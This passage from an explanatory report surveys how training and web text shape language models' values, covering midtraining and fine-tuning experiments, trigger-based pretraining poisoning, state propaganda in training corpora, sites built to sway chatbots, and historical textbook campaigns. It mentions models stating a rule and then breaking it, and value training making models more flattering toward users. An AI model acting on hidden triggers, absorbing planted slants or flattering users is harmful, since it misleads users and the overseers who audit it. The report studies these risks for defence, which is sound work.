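The 164 examples made almost no difference to the model's answers in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed both versions of the Charter-trained GLM model on the rules, asked how they would pick a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give the next order to the supplier entitled to it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two versions knew the Charter equally well and favoured rules over profit about equally often, although one followed the Charter in 90 per cent of its dispatch decisions and the other in 13 per cent.

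The fine-tuning may have changed only how the model dispatches ships, and its answers about suppliers may have accurately described how it would deal with them. The researchers cannot rule this out because they tested its conduct only in dispatching. Either way, an auditor who only talked to the model would have missed the change. In a related experiment, a model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

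Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers a questionnaire about its values. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly statements motivate them. The statements covered 20 human values, such as tradition, achievement and personal security. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to give one chosen value a low rating and keep its earlier ratings for the rest. On statements the model had not seen in training, its rating of the chosen value fell by about two points on average.

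The researchers next asked the models to judge real disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Qwen3 8B's judgements moved 11.4 percentage points in the expected direction, Llama 3.1 8B's 2.9 points and Falcon3 7B's only 0.9, although all three had changed their ratings by similar amounts. Falcon lowered its rating of personal security by more than two points, yet its judgements on that value moved 6.4 percentage points in the wrong direction. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, because an AI model decided which verdict each value implied. But the labels can't easily explain the differences between the three models, since all three were scored against the same ones.

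Training on values changed models' behavior in some cases. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen and Falcon to rate power low and concern for others high. In a set of text adventure games, Qwen's power-seeking then fell by about a fifth, while Falcon's behavior barely changed. A regulator or customer who wants to know how value-laden data has changed a model would therefore have to observe its decisions, preferably in situations where acting on the value means giving something up.

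### Side effects on other values

Training a model towards one value can also change its other values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence, in eight open models. For each value, they searched existing post-training datasets for pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed the value, then trained the models to prefer that answer.

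Some of the spillover was predictable. Models trained for creativity also talked about innovation, and models trained for justice talked about fairness. The effects on safety were less obvious. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer, even fewer than training for violence or deception did. Models trained for any of the 15 values became more validating towards users, which can turn into flattery. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would miss these changes.

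Arora and colleagues measured the side effects in models that were also explicitly instructed to express the value, so training alone may have smaller side effects. Another AI model labelled the answers by the value they expressed, and its labels were imperfect. Human annotators agreed with only 38 per cent of its empathy labels, although they agreed far more often on most other values.

Nie and colleagues found much less spillover. Ratings of the other 19 values changed by only 0.12 to 0.21 points on average, probably because the training data included instructions to keep those ratings the same. Arora and colleagues' data did not constrain other values. CaML's data did not either, and its model became less deferential to users. Suppliers of value-laden data could reduce such effects by including examples that keep other values steady, but they would have to identify the right values in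 advance.

### What decides whether a value lasts

Text that comes late in training has more effect per token on a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had received about ten times as many synthetic tokens spread over its whole training. A group that can't afford to pretrain a model could therefore get most of the benefit by further training someone else's.

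Training also shifts a model's values less once a developer has turned the model into an assistant. When Arora and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 to express a particular value, the share of its answers that expressed the value rose from 1.4 to 8.8 per cent on average. In the assistant version, training raised the share only from 2.8 to 4.3 per cent, while a simple written instruction raised it to 16.2 per cent. For anyone who runs a finished assistant, an instruction may therefore have a stronger effect than this kind of training, and it does not change the weights.

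Developers also have the advantage of being able to use reinforcement learning on realistic tasks at the end of training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that this improved behaviour well beyond the areas they had trained on, and that the gains lasted when people tried to counter them. Their method rewards the model for what it does, so it does not depend on the model turning a description of behaviour into actual behaviour.

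More midtraining data makes a model follow a value more often but hardly helps the value survive later contrary examples. In the dispatch experiment, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma followed the Charter in 18 per cent of decisions after one million tokens of midtraining, 39 per cent after five million and 65 per cent after 50 million. After the 164 contrary examples, those figures fell to 7, 7 and 9 per cent. Increasing GLM's midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the share that survived from 13 to only 17 per cent.

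Documents that apply a value to specific cases also seem to teach it far better than documents that only describe it. About half of the training documents worked through a specific case, and the rest only described the practice. With this mix, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma followed the Charter in 65 per cent of decisions. When the researchers used descriptions alone, the figure was 37 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the copy trained on unrelated documents.

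Much smaller amounts of planted text can teach a model a narrow behaviour tied to a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models produce gibberish whenever a certain string appeared, and the behaviour survived post-training when only one token in 100,000 came from the planted text. That does not mean a few documents can give a model a broad value. The model has only one response to learn, and ordinary post-training never contains the trigger, so it doesn't train the model out of the behaviour. A value has to affect decisions in many different situations, and post-training covers a lot of those with examples of its own.

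Whether a value lasts probably depends most on how far later training conflicts with it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) further trained the Llama model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had trained on animal-welfare documents. Training in general helpfulness weakened the model's compassion for animals, while training in coding preserved it, and the difference appeared with two datasets and two training methods. A plausible explanation is that a helpful assistant usually answers the question without raising the interests of animals, whereas coding has no bearing on them. This may be why CaML's model lost so much of its early lead after training on ordinary chat examples.

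Later training can weaken what a model has learned even without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a made-up programming language, and then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its rules and left out four others. After 1,024 examples, GLM's use of the omitted rules had fallen from 75 to 50 per cent, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma's had fallen from 48 to 9 per cent. A value that never comes up in post-training could fade in the same way, though this experiment tested rules of syntax rather than values.

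The heavier post-training of commercial models may remove even more of the shift. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues, whose models had no reasoning training. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and that midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

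A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters learned almost nothing about the Charter's priorities from the documents at any dose, while all the models with 12 billion or more learned a good deal. Above 12 billion, the effect of size is less clear. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gained no more from the documents than the 12-billion-parameter one. GLM gained more than either, but it comes from a different developer, so size may not be the reason. None of these three models kept much of the value after the contrary examples. Baines and colleagues expect that leading AI companies have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied for the study, so values that those companies plant in their own models may last longer.

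## Who is writing for the web in order to influence models?

The researchers in those experiments could feed text directly into a model, but most people who want to change a model's answers can only publish web pages and wait for developers' crawlers or chatbots' search tools to find them. The best-documented cases involve governments. Chinese propaganda was written to persuade people, but it has ended up in the training data of models around the world. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network republishes Russian propaganda on about 150 websites that pose as independent. An American firm, Clock Tower X, runs websites for the Israeli government under a public contract that mentions chatbots.

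A page can affect a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. With retrieval, the effect can begin soon after publication, the user often sees a link to the page, and the chatbot's operator can end the effect by blocking the site. With training, the effect takes months or years to appear, the user sees no link, and blocking the site does not undo it.

### Chinese state media in the training data

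*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of how government control of the media affects models. The researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

They started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

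Waight and colleagues point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. But that figure compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they also searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was still 12 to 1. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

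To test whether commercial models had learned from such text, the researchers gave them the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

Because a model can memorise propaganda without becoming more favourable to the government behind it, the researchers tested for such a shift in Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 articles, then used ordinary English examples to train it to answer questions. GPT-4o compared its answers to political questions in Chinese with those of a copy without the extra pretraining, and judged which were more favourable to China's government. After 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked the trained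 model's answers almost 80 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected if the articles had no effect. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

A commercial model would probably shift much less per article than Llama 2 did, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance the articles and was trained on them near the end, when text has the most effect.

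The researchers also found signs of the same slant in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were translated into one language to hide which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time on questions about other subjects. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same pattern when an AI judge compared the answers, and the pattern also appeared with real users' questions.

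The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders, the more favourable models' answers in its language were to its government, relative to their answers in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference across 38 countries.

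This correlation could have other causes. Some languages might make every answer sound more positive, but the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the trend in those answers. Fear of punishment may also keep citizens from criticising their government online. That would still be an effect of state control, but it would come from criticism missing from the training data.

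State media are also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some, including the New York Times, are suing AI companies for using their articles without payment. Each newspaper has good reasons for this, but the combined effect is that state media make up a larger share of the news that models can learn from. The six studies did not examine retrieval, but state media probably have the same advantage there, because a chatbot can only quote articles it has access to.

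Waight and colleagues expect the same to happen with any institution that publishes large amounts of consistently worded text, especially in a language that few people outside one country use. Their small test on official vaccination schedules supported this. A large company or church could therefore influence models in the same way without planning to.

### Pretraining or post-training?

Web text may not be the main source of a model's views on other countries. Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that these views come from post-training. They tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The researchers varied the countries'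 roles and order to cancel out any preference for the attacker or for the country named first. A score of 0 means no preference for or against China, and each additional point multiplies the odds of choosing China by about 2.7.

After pretraining alone, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from 0. After post-training it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The preference extended to invented countries. Of eight made-up names, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. All three Western models moved against China in post-training and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, though only Qwen clearly favoured China afterwards. With so few models, the pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

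When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, its score fell to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss preferences a model already has before post-training. They also can't tell whether Alibaba intended the shift, which could be a side effect of training for something else. The disputes in their test leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other topics on which they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest.

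The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Waight and colleagues mostly compared the same model's answers in different languages, while Bladon and Bent mostly compared models before and after post-training. When Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese, all seven pretrained models moved towards China, by between 0.06 and 0.81 points. That fits the idea that Chinese-language text carries the state's slant. However, the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which may have added to the effect. Alibaba's post-training moved Qwen by 3.06 points, so a developer seems able to shift a model far more than web text does.

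Results for the Chinese company DeepSeek also suggest that the developer matters more. In a comparison by Waight and colleagues, its R1 model gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of questions. Messing ranked its newer V4 Pro first among nine current models for favouring China, in both English and Chinese. American developers can collect the same Chinese web pages, so the difference probably comes from DeepSeek's choice of data, its post-training and the rules it must follow in China.

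Still, a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's politics. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (2026) compared models' positions with countries' positions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was furthest from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, both American models.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It copies almost all of its material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies influence operations, considers it almost certain that the network is aimed at models, though the evidence is circumstantial.

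In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

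Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Five of their own questions came from NewsGuard's report, and even if those five had produced all 21 bad answers, the rate for those questions would be 13 per cent. NewsGuard's figure therefore seems too high an estimate of how often the main chatbots repeat such claims. Ordinary users would come across them even less often, since both tests asked specifically about Russian disinformation.

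The two teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", in which the network floods the web so that models will absorb its claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources have hardly covered. All 34 citations of Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

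However, data voids and manipulation can go together. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory will at first be the only source on it, so the false story creates the void it fills. Alyukov and colleagues concede that people can create data voids on purpose. Their audit still suggests that, in April 2025, flooding the web had not got the network into chatbots' answers on subjects that other media had covered well, although this finding rests on only three questions.

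Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, four used the links to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the network's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The citations came from retrieval, and nearly all were in Copilot's answers, so Microsoft could have prevented most of them by blocking the sites. The audit can't show whether any of the models had also learned from the network's articles in training.

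The Pravda network can also reach models through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. A developer that blocks the network but trains on Wikipedia could still take in some of the network's claims, just as it could take in the work of undeclared paid editors.

### What Common Crawl had collected

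A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English alone by November 2025. The English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of a known text and checked whether the model continued the text word for word. They used the version without post-training.

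| Material | What Common Crawl had saved | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network articles in English | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No test possible, because most are newer than the model's training data |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
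| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China PR firms | Pages without the article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, in the cases reported |

The Glassbridge news articles did not reach Common Crawl's archive because they load through a script, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. RRN's pages did reach the archive, but Llama could not recite them, which DFRLab takes as a sign that Meta may not have trained on them. That is plausible, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, so Llama may have learned from RRN's pages without being able to recite them.

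Llama's ability to complete the RT article shows that it learned the text, but not that it would repeat the claim to someone who asked about Ukraine.

DFRLab goes too far in writing that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on issues that matter to Russia. Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 pages are 0.002 per cent of one month's collection. A similarly small share of planted praise did shift the small models in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but all of that text favoured the same few companies, whereas the Pravda articles cover many subjects. Any effect is likely to be strongest on obscure claims and in languages with little other text.

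Open-weight models are probably the most exposed. DFRLab points out that their developers, and smaller developers in general, rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them thoroughly. It recommends that developers check these archives for known propaganda before training. That would catch the Pravda sites, whose addresses researchers have already listed, but it would miss propaganda copied onto other sites, which made up most of the Chinese propaganda in CulturaX.

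### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Israel pays the firm Clock Tower X through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its course. It registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) on 18 September 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). FARA requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to declare it to the Justice Department and label what they publish.

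The contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, took this to mean new websites that would influence how models such as ChatGPT present a topic. The contract's other, more conventional requirements are that at least 80 per cent of the content be for young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, and that the firm reach 50 million views a month.

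The original contract was worth $6 million through the end of 2025. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a payment schedule of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. Most news reports put the total at $46.5 million, which matches these two amounts plus $9 million from a December 2025 update. But Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, describes the update as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million.

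Headlines that present the whole sum as the price of influencing chatbots are misleading. The schedule lists every payment as "Digital Advertising". The filing describes the work as part of a campaign against antisemitism and gives no separate figure for chatbots.

By March 2026, the firm had set up at least 11 websites, each with its own identity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Truth About Iran criticises the Iranian government. Justorium, a site about law, has accused Wikipedia's articles on Israel and Gaza of "coordinated bias and manipulation". Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month, according to a July 2026 investigation by Drop Site News, excerpted in the Quincy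 Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* (2026).

Evidence that the sites affect chatbots is recent and limited to a few examples. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. In July, Drop Site News asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the firm's sites. By October, ChatGPT had also cited material from Israel's campaigns, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate...* (2026).

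These are all effects of retrieval, and they don't establish that the sites changed any answer, because Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia. A reporter could check this by asking the same question with the firm's sites blocked. Drop Site also analysed training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed its work concluded that the campaign was succeeding. But the sites date only from late 2025, so models trained on older text cannot have learned from them, and a site's presence in training data doesn't prove that it changed the model's answers.

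Parscale's team told the news site Axios that it was "seeing success" with chatbots but gave no data. Israeli officials seem less satisfied with the firm's work as a whole. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which summarises a Time investigation, quotes the complaint that Parscale "was supposed to make things better" and that things had "only gotten worse".

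### What happened to the label

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the firm was correcting false claims by Iran, and that its filings already disclosed everything the newspaper had "uncovered". He called it "ethical and critical" to make sure that search engines and AI systems carry accurate information.

Clock Tower X has disclosed a great deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's public list shows ten filings of its materials on 2 June 2026 alone. Each of its websites has a label at the foot of the page naming Clock Tower X as the material's distributor and the State of Israel as the party it acts for. The same label appears on an Allyvia article in favour of a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel, which the firm filed in February 2026. In this respect the firm is more open than CaML's story competition, which told writers to keep the project's purpose out of their texts.

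But the label is meant for people who visit the page. Perplexity's one-word answer about military cooperation did not include it, so users would have had to open the link and scroll to the bottom to learn who had paid for the top source. Drop Site also asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the firm's websites, and reported that their answers did not reliably include the label either.

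The label is even less likely to survive training. The software that turns web pages into training text often removes menus and footers. If the label remains, it appears once at the end of an article, and nothing in next-token training teaches the model to mention it when repeating the article's claims.

When a chatbot retrieves web pages, its operator could solve much of the problem by checking cited sites against the Justice Department's public filings and showing the sponsor's name next to the link. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources, but it did not mention showing sponsors' names.

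Another project paid for by Israel was less open with visitors to its website. The Hanover Institute, a supposed think tank run by an American company called Piro, published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days, according to YAC News. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that Piro had declared the work under FARA and uploaded every article to the Justice Department's site. One invoice for developing the project, dated 30 April 2026, was for $900,000. Yet the institute's website at first said that it had no external funding. After news reports in August, the institute added a funding page maintaining that the earlier statement "was true when it was written", as The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game AI for propaganda* reported.

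## How did interest groups get their views into schoolbooks, and did it work?

Organised groups have campaigned to change schoolbooks for more than a century. A schoolbook is more valuable to an interest group than one of the websites that Clock Tower X runs for Israel, because once a board chooses it, whole classes have to read it for years. Some groups hid what they were doing, while others published their demands. For half a century, one of these open campaigns shaped what children in the American South learned.

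### How a book reaches the classroom

American education authorities write standards, which list what pupils should learn in each grade. Publishers then commission books to match. In about twenty states, a state board or commission approves books for all the state's schools, while elsewhere each school district chooses its own. Teachers decide how to use the book and what to hand out alongside it.

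A group can apply pressure at any of these points. It can pay the academics who write the books or whose research the authors rely on. It can threaten a publisher with lost sales, and a threat in one large state may change what pupils read in others, because a single edition is cheaper to produce. Publishers watch Texas's standards closely because it has the second-most pupils of any state (Schwartz, *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences*, 2026). An adoption board is a tempting target because a handful of people decide for everyone. A group can also bypass the process by sending free material straight to teachers.

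### The electric companies' hidden campaign

In the 1920s Americans disagreed about whether towns or private companies should own the electricity supply. The National Electric Light Association (NELA), the private companies' trade body, ran a large campaign against public ownership, most of it under other people's names. Its campaign budget rose from just over $500,000 in 1923 to more than $1 million in 1928, according to Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*. Local companies, which often paid to print and distribute the material, spent over $25 million on publicity and ordinary advertising in 1927. The campaign's publicity offices sent newspapers ready-made articles and wrote letters to the editor for prominent local people to sign. In 1923 New England's newspapers carried the equivalent of 156 pages of this material without naming its source.

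Academics were useful to NELA because the public thought they were impartial. M. H. Aylesworth, NELA's managing director, advised company managers to pay local economics professors a retainer of one or two hundred dollars a year. In 1926 every member of Congress and many universities received a pamphlet by E. A. Stewart, a professor at the University of Minnesota. Stewart compared the public power system in the Canadian province of Ontario with private companies in the United States, and concluded that farmers in Ontario paid no less for electricity. Nye reports that they paid about 40 per cent of what American farmers paid. NELA had sponsored the research, paid the printer and posted the copies, but the pamphlet did not mention the association.

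Even when a report named its sponsor, people who quoted it could leave the name out. The foreword to a Harvard Business School study of how much electricity crossed state lines stated that NELA had paid the costs. In January 1928 a spokesman for the investment banks used the study to argue before a Senate committee that the industry needed no federal inquiry. O'Connor's *Harvard Professor Heads Meetings of Professors and Utility Men* quotes his statement, which credited the figure to Harvard and did not mention NELA. The same thing happens when a chatbot repeats a sponsored web page but omits the sponsorship label at the bottom.

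The companies also went to the schools directly. In a single year, the New England Bureau of Public Service Information sent 289 schools literature labelled for use in English, current topics and debating classes. Gas and electric companies ran the bureau, but this was not clear from its name. NELA distributed 27,000 copies of a lecture called "The Romance of Power" to schools and colleges. NELA also encouraged publishers to rewrite textbooks, produced books for school libraries and campaigned to have other books removed from the curriculum.

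This came out because the Senate ordered an inquiry. Between 1928 and 1934 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, collected more than 11,000 pages of testimony and internal documents. Teachers also began their own investigation in November 1928, when the National Education Association, their main organisation, appointed a committee of ten under Edwin Broome, the head of Philadelphia's schools. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* quotes Broome's early statement that schools should "teach children how to think, not what to think" and should not use material meant to advertise or bring profit to anyone. The Save-Our-Schools Committee, a rival group that included the philosopher John Dewey, promised to fight the propaganda but seemed to lose interest once the larger association had taken up the matter.

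Broome's rule was sensible but hard to apply, because teachers first had to recognise that a pamphlet was advertising. It also treated both sides of a controversial question as equally unsuitable for indoctrination, which does not help a textbook author decide what to write about who should own power stations.

Nobody measured whether the campaign changed pupils' minds. The page counts and print runs show how much material the companies distributed, and Nye concedes that the total effect is hard to assess. Private plants still had more than five times the generating capacity of public ones in 1978, but that could have many causes. In the short run the exposure hurt the industry. The New England bureau dropped the slogan that offered its literature to schools, and in 1933 the companies dissolved NELA and set up a new association. Despite a decade of propaganda from the industry, Congress that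 year also created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge public power scheme of the kind NELA had fought. The Depression probably had more to do with its creation than the FTC's hearings did.

### The Measuring Rod

The United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC), an association of white Southern women founded in 1894, openly sought to vindicate the states that had fought to leave the Union in the Civil War. Its members promoted the "Lost Cause", a version of history in which the South had fought for states' rights rather than slavery and had treated enslaved people kindly. According to *Dixie's Daughters* (Cox, 2003), they hoped to turn a military defeat into a political and cultural victory that would preserve white supremacy.

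In 1919 three Confederate heritage associations set up a joint committee on textbooks, with five members from each. Its best-known member, Mildred Lewis Rutherford, wrote a 23-page pamphlet called *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books*. According to the Library of Virginia, its rules excluded books that described secession as rebellion, gave slavery as the cause of the war, described slaveholders as cruel and unjust, glorified Abraham Lincoln, or vilified Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president. Schools were to reject such books, and libraries were to write "Unjust to the South" on their title pages. To make the rules more convincing, Rutherford supported them mostly with quotations from Northerners, and she quoted no Black people.

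A rulebook like this let people who had read little history judge a textbook in an afternoon. Rutherford also listed approved and condemned books, and the magazine *Confederate Veteran* printed the lists every month.

The UDC had been putting pressure on schools well before then. Facing South's *Twisted Sources* follows the campaign in North Carolina. By 1905, the UDC's textbook committee there was telling members that superintendents across the state had assured it they used no offensive books, though the committee had reason to exaggerate because it was reporting on its own work. In 1906 the state created a textbook commission that took over most textbook choices from local boards, so the UDC had one body to persuade instead of dozens. The governor promised to appoint only people loyal to the Lost Cause, and by 1916 the UDC was sending the commission its own reviews of history books. UDC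 members at times sat on the state textbook commissions in both North Carolina and Texas.

Even so, in early 1920 the North Carolina commission approved *American History* by David Muzzey, a well-known historian who named slavery as the cause of the Civil War. The UDC protested to the state superintendent, E. C. Brooks, who offered to have the publisher edit the passages it disliked, but the UDC demanded a ban. Over the next two years its members wrote letters to Brooks and the commission's chair, placed stories in newspapers and complained to the governor. Brooks could not drop the book immediately because the state bought textbooks under two-year contracts, but in 1922 the commission did not renew Muzzey's. Brooks told a colleague that rival publishers were stirring up the trouble, so the campaign may also have served commercial interests.

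Publishers had a commercial reason to give in. Facing South reports that they often produced two versions of the same book, a cautious one for the South and a more accurate one for everyone else, instead of writing a Lost Cause book to sell only in the South. After another campaign against Muzzey's book in the 1930s, its publisher sold a watered-down version in Alabama. Someone who retrains an open-weight model can make a similar regional edition without asking the original developer.

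The campaign was much less successful when its organizers could not control who made the decision. In 1907 the UDC offered $100 for the best essay on the Confederate general Robert E. Lee by a student at Columbia University's Teachers' College in New York. The judges, three university and college presidents, gave the prize to Christine Boyson, a student from Minnesota who called Lee a traitor and most Southerners "densely ignorant". One of the judges, Edwin Alderman, defended the decision, saying the prize was for an essay, "not a eulogy". The UDC later chose new judges and moved its scholarship elsewhere. Cox treats the episode as a minor setback in a campaign that was highly successful in the South.

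The UDC's influence declined from the 1930s, but in the 1950s Virginia's politicians commissioned new textbooks that portrayed enslaved people as happy, and schools used them into the 1970s. The books' effect on readers' beliefs is harder to show. Facing South cites a 2011 poll in which 48 per cent of Americans thought the Civil War was mainly about states' rights and 38 per cent thought it was mainly about slavery. But the poll covered the whole country, and the states' rights answer was most common among people under 30, who were too young to have used these books. White Southern families also passed on the same story at home and put up monuments to it.

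The campaigners worked openly, publishing their rules and lists of condemned books and addressing letters to officials by name. Black Southerners had the strongest reason to object, but the Southern states had stopped most of them from voting, so the governors and commissioners had little to fear from them.

### The Texas board

Texas has held public hearings on textbooks for decades, and Mel and Norma Gabler, a conservative couple from Longview, gained considerable influence through them. From 1961 they read textbooks line by line and sent the State Board of Education long lists of objections. Until 1983 members of the public could speak only against a book, so its supporters could not answer the Gablers. In 1974, with the Gablers' support, the board required biology books to present evolution as only one of several explanations of human origins. It dropped the rule ten years later, after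 the state's attorney general found it unconstitutional. Even the Gablers' opponents had to admit that some of their work was useful. In the early 1990s the couple found hundreds of factual errors in history books, and the board fined the publishers.

A 1995 law largely limited the board to rejecting books that contained factual errors or failed to cover the state's standards. Campaigners who wanted different books therefore had to change the standards, although a 2023 law has since given the board more say over the materials themselves. Jeremy Stern, a historian who reviews state standards, told Schwartz that the standards adopted in 2010 were "very openly right-wing". He called a 2018 update a sincere attempt to move towards the centre. In 2022 conservative organisations and some parents objected to a draft that gave more space to diverse groups, and the board put off the revision until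 2025.

The new revision began in September 2025, when the board's 15 elected members voted 8 to 7 for a plan that gives more time to Texas and the United States and less to the rest of the world. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it (The Texas Tribune, *State Board of Education OKs Texas-heavy social studies plan*, 2025). Board members then chose nine advisers, including the Christian activist David Barton (The Texas Tribune, *Christian activist David Barton will advise Texas State Board of Education*, 2025). Almost none of the nine had taught in Texas schools, whereas teachers had led earlier revisions.

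In a letter in April 2026, *Frazier Statement April 2026* (2026), the board's five Democrats pointed to a $70,000 grant from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that campaigned for the new standards. The money went to a university centre run by Donald Frazier, one of the nine advisers, and the foundation's tax filing gave its purpose as developing state standards. The Democrats complained that nobody had told the whole board and asked for an independent investigation. According to The Texas Tribune, the filing dates from 2024 and the board did not appoint Frazier until 2025, so the grant may not have been meant to buy an adviser's vote. It still paid for work on standards in which the foundation had a stake. The Republican majority approved the draft standards later the same week.

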